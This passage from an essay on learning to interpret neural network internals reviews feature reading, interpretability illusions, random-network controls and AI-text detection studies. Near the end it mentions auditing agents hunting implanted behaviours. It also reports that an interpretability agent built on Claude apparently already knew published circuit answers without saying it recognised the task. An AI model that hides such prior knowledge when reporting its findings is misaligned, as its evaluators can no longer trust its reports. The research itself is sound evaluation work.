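Another family of units confused the researchers at first. These units respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. This seemed simple once the researchers had worked it out, and they saw the same kind of unit in several other networks. If reading internals is a skill, people presumably acquire it this way. As in chick sexing, an experienced reader could teach a beginner the cue in one sentence.

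After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron was understandable. But they did not report how often their guesses were right or how they compared with less experienced readers, and they described their evidence that the same features recur across networks as anecdotal. Some neurons are also easy to misread. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a reader who sees only the cats will confidently misinterpret it.

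### One cycle of guessing and testing

Suppose a reader is studying one sparse autoencoder feature in a language model. A tool lists the twenty passages on which the feature is most active. They all describe court cases, and most contain the word "appeal", so the reader guesses that the feature stands for legal appeals. The passages don't show whether this is right, because "court rulings" and "the word 'appeal'" would fit them too, and all three guesses feel about equally right. That feeling is a poor guide, because researchers have obtained plausible explanations even from networks with random weights, as the next section describes.

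The reader then predicts how active the feature will be on text that the tool didn't show. The most useful texts are those for which the rival guesses lead to different predictions, such as a charity's appeal for blankets, a judgment that reverses a verdict without using the word "appeal", and a match report in which the referee cancels a goal after watching the replay. The reader writes down a prediction for each and runs the model, which takes seconds. If the feature is inactive on the charity's appeal but active on the judgment and the match report, the reader learns that the guess "legal appeals" was too narrow, without having to ask for anyone's opinion.

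Next, the reader tests the interpretation by intervening on the feature. If the feature stands for overturned decisions, switching it off should make the model less likely to finish a sentence about a disputed election with the word "annulled". The reader can compare the probability of that word with the feature on and off, which shows whether the feature affects it. Amplifying a feature is often less conclusive. If the reader only judges that the new output sounds more like the concept, they are again relying on a feeling of fit. Amplifying the feature enough can also make a model write things that the feature never causes at its normal strength.

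Finally, the reader revises the description to "decisions that somebody overturns". This description fits every result so far only because the reader wrote it to, so its first real test will be the next batch of unseen text.

Of these steps, only prediction and intervention give a result that doesn't depend on the reader, and only if the reader commits to a prediction beforehand. Reading examples, guessing and revising can feel just as productive, but someone who spends a month naming features from their top examples sees many examples and gets almost no feedback. The choice of test texts also matters, because a reader who tries only passages about courts is in the same position as Hogarth's personnel manager, who saw only the high scorers at work.

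Feedback is also limited to small claims. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about a circuit covers much less than a claim about a whole model's behaviour, although they hope to build claims about whole models from many claims about circuits. A reader who concludes that a model is honest can't confirm or refute this within minutes by checking activations. A good record on single features may therefore be little evidence of skill at judging whole models, just as the intelligence analyst's good record on short-term forecasts is little evidence of skill at long-term ones. Researchers can supply the missing answers by implanting behaviours in models, and a later section looks at auditors who practise on such models.

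### Fast and slow skills

Researchers still describe the subject in biological terms. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Neel Nanda said he wanted interpretability researchers to do "model biology" on systems that behave worryingly and tell people whether to be concerned. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models through their weights and activations. He considers it an unusually easy field to learn alone, because it needs only modest computing power and many experiments give results quickly. He advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days, before attempting longer work.

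Nanda sorts the skills of research by how long a person waits for feedback, and recommends learning the fast ones first.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting the result of a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; recognizing a bad idea without doing a project on it |
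| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda makes an important exception within the top row, which otherwise seems to support the hopeful view. Interpreting a single result is mostly a fast skill, but people are slow to learn to spot subtle illusions, where a result only appears to support a claim. One of the exercises he suggests shows why. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtracts the model's average activations on the sad prompts from those on the happy ones, and adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. A second model then rates how happy the writing is. The learner knows at once that something is wrong if the score doesn't go up. A higher score means the code probably works, but it is much weaker evidence of what the added direction represents.

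Nanda also warns that being convinced of a hypothesis doesn't make it true, and that novices often become convinced of a research direction before they can recognize a bad one. Kahneman worried about this same combination of confidence and lack of skill. Nanda's timetable is advice from an experienced mentor, not a measurement of how fast people learn. Barez and colleagues also published code notebooks with their 2026 survey so that readers could build intuition by running experiments, but they don't report whether people who use the notebooks become more accurate.

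The amount of practice looks manageable. At the pace of the participants who studied tree branches and bodies of water, a person would get through nearly 40 features in an eight-hour day. In the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, 100 trials were apparently too few, but a beginner would pass that number in three days and could do several thousand in a few months.

### People who learned to spot AI-written text

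To test directly whether reading model internals can be learned, researchers could give some beginners feedback on their guesses about features, give others none, and then test both groups on new features. The nearest evidence comes from a different task. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with much the same design, involving 254 native speakers of Czech. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words and had to pick the human-written passage in each pair. Both passages continued the same original text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A randomly assigned group learned the right answer after every pair, while the rest saw only their overall results at the end.

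People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who didn't and 50% for guessing. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair, while the other group didn't improve. Participants tended to assume at first that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the AI passage easier to read in roughly 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption without removing it. Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback were least accurate, and below chance, on the answers they felt surest about.

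Because Milička and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, feedback very likely caused the difference. They didn't test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to another model. Most participants were students or other volunteers from a university's pool, with an average age of 24. Those who had studied computer science did better than some other groups when they got feedback, but the whole sample included only 11 of them. How often people used AI made no detectable difference.

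That last result seems to conflict with *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by AI, and to judge whether each was AI-written and explain why. Four people who didn't use AI for writing correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about half of the human ones. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 3% of the human ones. Neither group received feedback.

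However, the five had passed a test to be included. One came from the original group of annotators. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience and kept only the four who scored at least 4 out of 5 on some hard examples and at least 54 out of 60 on the first full set of articles. The 92.7% comes from that same set, so the selection probably inflated it. The skill was still real, because the majority verdict of the five was wrong only once on 240 further articles. But the study can't show that frequent use generally makes people good at this, since six of the ten recruits had similar experience and didn't qualify.

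The type of use may also explain the apparent conflict. One of the four weak detectors used chatbots every day, but not for writing. An editor who works on AI drafts sees thousands of examples and knows where each one came from. Asking people how often they use AI doesn't separate this editor from someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

General experience of good writing in one's own field seems to help much less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, covers studies in which coaches mostly couldn't recognize AI training plans and spine surgeons couldn't recognize AI personal statements. University lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Short training has had modest effects. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, only to about 55%. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes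 a study in which language teachers' accuracy rose from 61% to 67% after brief exposure and some self-training. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), accuracy on news articles rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements, but the 1,054 participants averaged only about two judgements each, so evidence for the rise must come from a small minority of them.

Together these studies give decent support to one premise, that people can learn unfamiliar cues in AI-made material when they know the right answers. They offer little support for the view's other premises. Participants judged output in a language they had read all their lives and chose between two answers, whereas someone reading internals faces unfamiliar numbers and has to come up with the possible answers. Text from one model also has a common style, so the word "testament" may help with the hundredth article as much as with the first. But a sparse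 autoencoder feature for overturned decisions has little in common with the feature listed after it. If people learn something from one feature that helps with the next, it is more likely to be a way of testing guesses than a set of signs to recognize, and none of the detection studies measured that skill.

### How long a learned cue lasts

One objection is that models and tools change every few months, so a reader's knowledge may be out of date before it is useful. This happened abruptly to one of Russell and colleagues' five experts, who caught 28 of 30 articles by GPT-4o even after paraphrasing, but only 5 of 30 by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when o1-Pro had instructions to avoid typical signs of AI. The expert had treated contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, and o1-Pro used them often. The other four relied on different clues and still caught at least 90% of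 the ordinary o1-Pro articles.

Cues can also stop working because people publish them. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after commentators identified it in early 2024 as a word that ChatGPT overused. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overused, kept becoming more common, so authors had apparently learned which words to remove.

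How serious an expired cue is depends on how quickly people can replace it. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its software detectors did much worse on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared after the detectors were trained. Adding 1,150 passages by the two models, about 1.5% of the training data, raised the detection rate for GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs from 27.4% to 64.5%. People may also be able to update from few examples, since Milička and colleagues' participants improved within 17 pairs. The expert who failed on o1-Pro had no chance to update because nobody pointed out the mistakes.

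Whether experience reading one network's internals helps with another depends largely on how similar the networks are. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if features didn't recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Models have kept changing since then. In their survey, Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of recurrence, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms and patterns of computation. They find less support for the strong form, in which internal representations converge, and recent studies have found the evidence for it fragile. So an experienced reader can probably expect familiar kinds of mechanism in a new model, but shouldn't expect them to take the same form.

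Tools may become outdated faster than models. Nanda describes a series of fads in which a method is very popular for about a year, until researchers find its limits and move on. His list includes small models trained on artificial tasks, some of which he worked on himself, and, more controversially, minor refinements of sparse autoencoders. Expertise in any one of these would soon have lost much of its value, but the habit of writing down a prediction, or of checking the inputs that only weakly activate a feature, would have stayed useful through every change of tool.

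Supporters of the hopeful view also argue, with good reason, that the guess-and-intervene cycle gives readers feedback on a new model from its first day. Doctors facing a new disease may wait months to learn which early signs mattered, but a reader can test old cues on a new network in an afternoon and discard those that fail. This requires access to the weights, however, which the companies with the strongest models don't publish. Readers outside those companies have to practise on other models and can't check for themselves whether what they have learned applies to the strongest ones.

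## The view that readers take plausible stories for mechanisms

Readers get feedback from the guess-and-intervene cycle only if they complete it, and many interpretations stop at the first guess. Sceptics argue that guessing without testing won't make anyone more accurate. People can find something in common among almost any set of examples, and a wrong interpretation feels as convincing as a right one, so someone who only looks at examples seldom finds out which they have. A reader who has named a thousand features will name the next one faster and more confidently, but may be no more likely to get it right.

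There is good evidence that people see meaning too easily and that researchers often rate features without learning whether they were right. The claim about practice is an inference from this evidence, because the studies didn't follow readers over time. If the claim is right, experienced readers are prone to what Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

### Early warnings

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition. They wrote that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They also warned that people looking through visualizations can see their own expectations in them, as in a Rorschach test. They thought intuition could suggest hypotheses but should not be used to test them, and they wanted researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, which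 specify in advance what result would prove them wrong.

Their main example was the heat map. In a 2018 experiment they cited, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers, and many heat-map methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. People's attention is drawn to outlines too, so a map that highlights the edge of a cat looks right regardless of what the network did.

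Leavitt and Morcos also explained how a feature visualization can mislead. For example, a neuron might respond to static, like the picture on an untuned television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

The best-known warning came a year later and concerned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each of several neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia collection began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw only one collection would have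 been satisfied with the interpretation it suggested. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

They also measured how easily people find patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction in activation space, or a random selection.

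| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The bottom row partly supports the claim that people see meaning everywhere, since at least one annotator found a pattern in more than half of the random selections. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others. But the two annotators agreed on a pattern far more often for top examples than for random selections, so they were usually noticing something real about the sentences. Their mistake would be to assume that the neuron stood for the same pattern.

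Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, so the top examples for almost any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood. Similarly, the ten northernmost people in a country probably live near one another and share an accent, but this doesn't mean that going north gives people that accent, and the ten northernmost people in another country would have a different one. The researchers also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, so not every apparent meaning was an illusion. They concluded that researchers should check interpretations on several collections of text.

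### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A type of analysis that was standard at the time found places in the fish's brain whose signals correlated with the photographs. A scan measures so many places at once that some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

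*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It calls an explanation a "dead salmon" when a method produces it for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The usual test system is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects such results for most of the field's main methods.

| Method | What it gives the reader | Result with random weights |
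|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | The parts of an input that influenced the output | The maps can still look plausible |
| Probes | A simple classifier that detects a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from activations | Probes can still be highly accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of features | Many features still seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | A small part of the network that seems to perform a task | In toy networks, many incompatible circuits fit |
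| Causal abstraction | A match between parts of the network and the steps of a proposed algorithm | A match can still be found |

These results cast doubt on whether the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions holds. If a clear pattern in a feature's top examples is a valid cue to something the model has learned, such patterns should be more common in trained networks than in random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described a sample of the features and then used each description to judge whether marks in new passages showed where the feature was active. Descriptions of features from the random networks often scored about as well as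 those from the trained networks, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that represented a word with new random numbers each time it occurred.

The judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been fooled. Many of the descriptions of random networks may have been accurate. A random network still represents each word differently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "river" and very little else. The description "the word river" is then correct, but it doesn't describe anything the model learned in training.

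Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers were less tied to single words in the trained models, while features in the random networks stayed simple in every layer. Readers might therefore become more accurate by learning to distrust single-word features, but not by looking only for a clear pattern. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

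### When several explanations fit

Circuit discovery and causal abstraction both depend on intervening in the network, which on the hopeful view is the best source of feedback. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny example to show how an intervention can mislead. A network copies its input, which is either 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One reader switches off B, sees that the output still always matches the input, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes that the mechanism is B. Both ran an experiment and got the result they had predicted.

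Readers would see what they had missed if they ran a different experiment. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, and so does setting B to 1, so both units affect the output. The right intervention is easy to think of in a network this small. Large networks contain many redundant pathways, some of which operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish these pathways.

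The paper describes this as a deeper problem than the one with the salmon. A statistical correction can remove false alarms, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit all the results equally well. The lists of features that people read have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one example with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete inventory of what the model uses. Someone could therefore describe every feature on one list correctly and still be wrong about how the model works.

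### A random-network control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state what they are trying to explain and compare the explanation with explicit alternatives, the simplest of which is that a random network would have given the same result. They should also report how much the explanation changes with different data or random seeds. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

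To test this, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random copies of it, and then calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them scored at least as well as the trained network. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network, and 30 of 100 random copies do as well or better. Then p is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the score is weak evidence that the network learned anything relevant. If none of the copies did as well, p would be 1/101, or about 0.01. By convention, researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, which is possible with as few as 20 copies.

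The paper tries this on BERT and film reviews. At each layer, a probe used a sentence's average activations to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers trained and tested the probes on 1,000 sentences, then repeated the procedure with 100 random copies of the model. The probes did well compared with guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. This is probably because even a random network gives "dreadful" and "superb" different activations, and a probe can learn which word goes with which kind of review. A reader who saw only the comparison with guessing could easily have concluded that BERT works out sentiment from the first layer onwards.

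BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech significantly better from the middle layers of the trained model than from the random copies. A third experiment used a small Pythia model's activations for place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The model's initial representations of the words already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so in this case the control supports the claim that the model builds up some representation of location.

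*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar, because it rules out only one alternative. The test also evaluates the explanation, not the reader. But researchers could use the same idea to test readers, by mixing features from random networks with features from trained ones and asking which are which. Since the correct answers would be known, researchers could compare how well specialists and laypeople do.

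### Who rates the features

Researchers often evaluate features by looking at them and deciding whether they make sense. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for several small language models in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Two of them inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder. Their criteria were fairly strict, requiring, for example, a clear pattern in all of a feature's top 20 examples and in a sample of weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, an average of 80% of features passed.

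Kissane and colleagues warn that the raters may have been overconfident about some features and may have missed more abstract patterns in others. They also give margins of error, which are wide because the samples were small. In a layer where 60% of the features passed, the range is 41% to 77%. This range accounts for chance in which features the raters saw, but not for the possibility that they misread them.

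The crowdworkers who rated features for Marks and colleagues were also specialists, all from a single Slack channel of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues say this certainly influenced the results, and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. They also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

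Some studies take more precautions. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), five expert raters judged 150 features from one model and seven judged 192 from another. The raters saw the features in random order and didn't know which type of autoencoder had produced them. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a similar study with five raters. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the scores from an automated system. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible.

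Blinding stops raters from favouring a method they invented, which is a serious risk when they are also the authors, but it doesn't help them find out what a feature does. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also didn't know where their sentences came from, and they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

Agreement shows that a judgement doesn't depend on one person's taste, but people with the same training can make the same mistake. Two raters who both overlook grammar will agree that a feature for plural nouns is about politics if its top examples happen to be political. In the BERT study, the annotators disagreed on only 8% of neurons about whether there was a pattern, although the patterns often changed from one collection of text to another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure interpretability, so raters may agree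 about the wrong thing.

Some studies use raters who are not specialists, and some ask for predictions rather than opinions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid online workers five cents per task and used their answers to estimate how closely descriptions of neurons matched the neurons' activations. In *C²R* (2026), three people recruited at a university, with school-level English, each made 450 predictions about when features would be active. These predictions could be checked, but the study tested whether a language model could replace human judges and included no specialists for comparison.

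Researchers can also evaluate features without asking for opinions about them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to concepts that people had already labelled in images. They then made pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one attribute. If a feature is said to represent that attribute but responds in the same way to both images, the interpretation is wrong, however plausible it seemed. This provides a ground truth for what a feature detects, but not for how the model uses it.

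### Skill in reading and skill in testing

Defenders of the hopeful view reply that these failures all came from interpretations that had not been tested, and that specialists discovered them. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with a single collection of text and thought that many neurons had clear meanings, then found the illusion when they tried to confirm those meanings on other text. Specialists also devised the random-network controls. If specialists only told one another plausible stories, they probably would not have produced this evidence against their own methods.

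In one paper, Kissane and colleagues rated most features by inspection but investigated one much more thoroughly. This feature seemed to be active when the current word had appeared earlier in the text followed by "board", which made "board" likely to come next. They tested two rival explanations. If the feature responded to any repeated pair of words, it should have been active throughout a random text that they repeated, but it was active only for "board". If it predicted "board" in any context, it should have been active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it wasn't until they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. After these tests, they had good reason to believe their interpretation of this feature, and much less reason to believe their interpretations of the features they had only inspected.

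*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) partly supports this reply. It finds that research based on interventions states falsifiable hypotheses more often than Leavitt and Morcos found in the work they criticized, though most of these hypotheses are still only weakly or moderately falsifiable. A properly testable claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, a predictable effect and clear criteria for success, and current methods often can't supply all three.

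The reply is a good defence of the field, but a weaker defence of individual readers. If specialists need a control to find out whether their own interpretations are right, their first impression of a feature deserves little more trust than a layperson's. Their advantage may lie mostly in knowing how to test that impression. An experiment that shows specialists and laypeople the same pictures, and lets neither group run the model, doesn't measure that advantage. If the two groups did equally well, this would be evidence that expertise doesn't help people interpret the pictures, but it wouldn't show whether expertise helps them test their interpretations.

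Some skill in testing is also easy to pass on. A beginner with the right software could run a random-network control in an afternoon, much as Biederman and Shiffrar's novices could use the professionals' cue once someone pointed it out. Choosing which alternatives to test is probably harder. Kissane and colleagues had found hundreds of features that respond to repeated pairs of words, so they naturally asked whether the "board" feature was more general than it looked. A newcomer might not have thought to ask. Experience may therefore help readers mainly by letting them think of more ways an interpretation could be wrong.

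Whether testing also improves people's first guesses is a separate question, which a researcher could answer with a fairly simple experiment. Participants would write down an interpretation of each feature, and their confidence in it, before running any tests. If these initial interpretations became more accurate over several hundred features, participants would be learning to interpret features before testing them, whereas improvement only in their final conclusions would mean they were learning to test.

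## The view that better instruments matter more than better readers

On this view, if experienced readers are better mainly because they know what to test, someone can build those cues into a procedure, a display or a program, and the user's background then matters little. Biederman and Shiffrar did this for chick sexing with brief written instructions. Borowski and colleagues changed the display and found that natural photographs helped their participants more than synthesized images. If the view is right, a better tool should help everyone and leave specialists with only a small lead.

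### Formulas and clinicians

The oldest evidence comes from the debate that Meehl's 1954 book started about two ways of making predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call a prediction clinical when a person thinks over the data about a case, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. They call it mechanical when a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the data into an answer, so anyone who follows it gets the same result. In 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

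*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. More importantly for this question, the clinicians' training and experience did not measurably change this advantage. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the advantage as small but consistent, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and adds that a review limited to mental-health practitioners also favoured statistical models.

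Clinical psychologists met Meehl's findings with "hostility and disbelief", according to Kahneman, whom *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes. Some of the later objections are reasonable. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) points out that many reviews combine studies from medicine, finance and education, so it is hard to know what they imply for a doctor making a diagnosis. Simple rules of thumb, which some psychologists propose as models of human judgement, have also occasionally been more accurate than statistical models.

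The more recent *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) found almost no difference between therapists and a statistical program in predicting which of roughly 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and the program 67%, a gap that could easily be chance. Predicting that every patient would stop would have been right 49% of the time. Adding the therapists' predictions to the program's did not improve the program's accuracy. The study found no sign that therapists became more accurate as they treated more patients, or were more accurate when they felt more confident.

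A formula can only combine variables that somebody has thought to measure, so several scholars cited in the geopolitical forecasting paper propose that people choose the variables and statistical models combine them. A formula also needs past cases with known outcomes. These are scarce in psychiatry, but a researcher can find out when a feature is active by running the model on more text.

### Scoring descriptions without specialists

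A feature description can be scored without asking an expert whether it seems right. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) published their instructions in *C²R*. A language model called the explainer receives 15 short passages in which a feature is active, with the relevant words marked, and writes a description of at most 30 words. In their example, the marked words include "circular", "round" and "cylindrical", in passages about such things as Moon craters and mosquito bites, and the explainer describes the feature as active on words for round or circular shapes.

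A second language model, the judge, receives only this description and 15 new passages. It lists the passages in which it predicts the feature will be active. Five of the passages are easy, including one about a drawing with two big round holes. Another passage mentions "the eleventh round" of a racing season, so the correct answer depends on whether the feature responds to the shape or just to the word. A program then checks the judge's answers against the feature's real activations, and the score is the proportion of correct answers. Jin and colleagues compared five types of autoencoder. Four scored 91% or 92%, and the other scored 88%.

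To find out whether the language model judge could stand in for people, Jin and colleagues had their three university recruits write their own descriptions of 30 features and then make predictions from them. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. If the example is typical, this is well above chance, because two judges who each picked a third of the passages at random would agree on only 56% of them. Their scores for whole features agreed less closely, with an average correlation of 0.74. A likely reason is that most features scored near the top, which leaves little variation to correlate.

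The study had no specialists for comparison, but if a judge is right 92% of the time, a specialist can do at most eight percentage points better. Features that are hard to put into words would better test whether expertise helps.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave people an even simpler task. Online workers look at a photograph and say whether it contains a named thing, such as a lizard. They don't have to know that a neuron is involved. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations:

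ρ = average of (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on photograph i, cᵢ is 1 if the photograph contains the thing and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations.

In most earlier studies, workers saw the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly and judged whether a description of the neuron fitted them. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and its description is "animals". All the top photographs show animals, so workers will approve the description, even though the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses. Measuring the correlation between the neuron's activation and how well the description fits across all the photographs reveals the mistake.

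Having three workers check every photograph would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Checking a random sample would be cheaper, but the sample might contain no lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used an image-recognition program to guess which photographs showed lizards, and picked photographs mainly according to that guess and the neuron's activation. They then weighted the answers to correct for the biased selection. This method reduced the number of labels they needed by a factor of about 30.

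Workers also made mistakes in about 13% of their answers, which is a serious problem when what they are looking for is rare. If 10 photographs in 1,000 contain a lizard, one worker will correctly report about 9 of them and wrongly report about 129 others. The researchers therefore accounted for how rare lizards were when they combined answers. In the simplest version, each photograph starts with a 1% chance of containing a lizard. If two of three workers say yes, the chance rises only to about 6%, though a majority vote would have counted the photograph as containing one. If all three say yes, it rises to about 75%. Better ways of combining answers cut the cost by another factor of five, and the whole study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

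All the expertise went into designing the task. Knowing how neural networks work wouldn't help a worker who can already recognize a lizard. But someone first had to notice that the top photographs were the wrong test, and the method only works for descriptions of things workers can recognize.

### Agents that run the experiments

Scoring a description is one step in the cycle of guessing and testing, and researchers now use AI agents for the other steps too. An agent is a language model that can choose actions, such as running a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. AuditBench's investigator agent looks for behaviours implanted in a model, while other agents try to work out how a model performs a task.

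Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of the second kind from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it the parts of a circuit that earlier researchers had found and asked it what each part did. Most of the parts were attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In one task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The agent looked at which words a head attended to, replaced the head's output with its output on a different sentence, and wrote new sentences to test its hypotheses. It used its tools about 14 times for each part.

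Another language model compared the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six circuits. The agent seemed competitive, although its explanations usually didn't match the published ones perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then examined the grading and found several problems.

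### When experts supply the answers

Grading an agent this way assumes that the experts were right. The experts had called one head in a small Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or piece of a word just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is still far more often than if it spread its attention evenly, and the experts had named the head for its role in one type of sentence, so the label may be accurate for that task but not as a general description. In another circuit, several heads that experts said fetched the right object from a sentence often behaved differently in tests on 500 examples.

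Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on expert labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change can therefore serve as a distance between the heads. Let a be a head's average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

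s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and a grouping's score is the average over its heads. It can range from −1 to 1, and is high when heads that do the same job are grouped together.

On five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07 on average, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts had found something real and beat the agent's average on every task, though only slightly on two, but their scores were much closer to 0 than to 1. The check also can't show whether a description is right, because researchers could group heads correctly and still be wrong about what the group does.

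The agent may also have known the answers in advance. When the researchers asked Claude about the best-known of the six circuits, it listed the heads by number and explained their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it hadn't mentioned recognizing the task, and it had rarely used the published terms. On a task about which object is in which box, it could guess an algorithm much like the published one.

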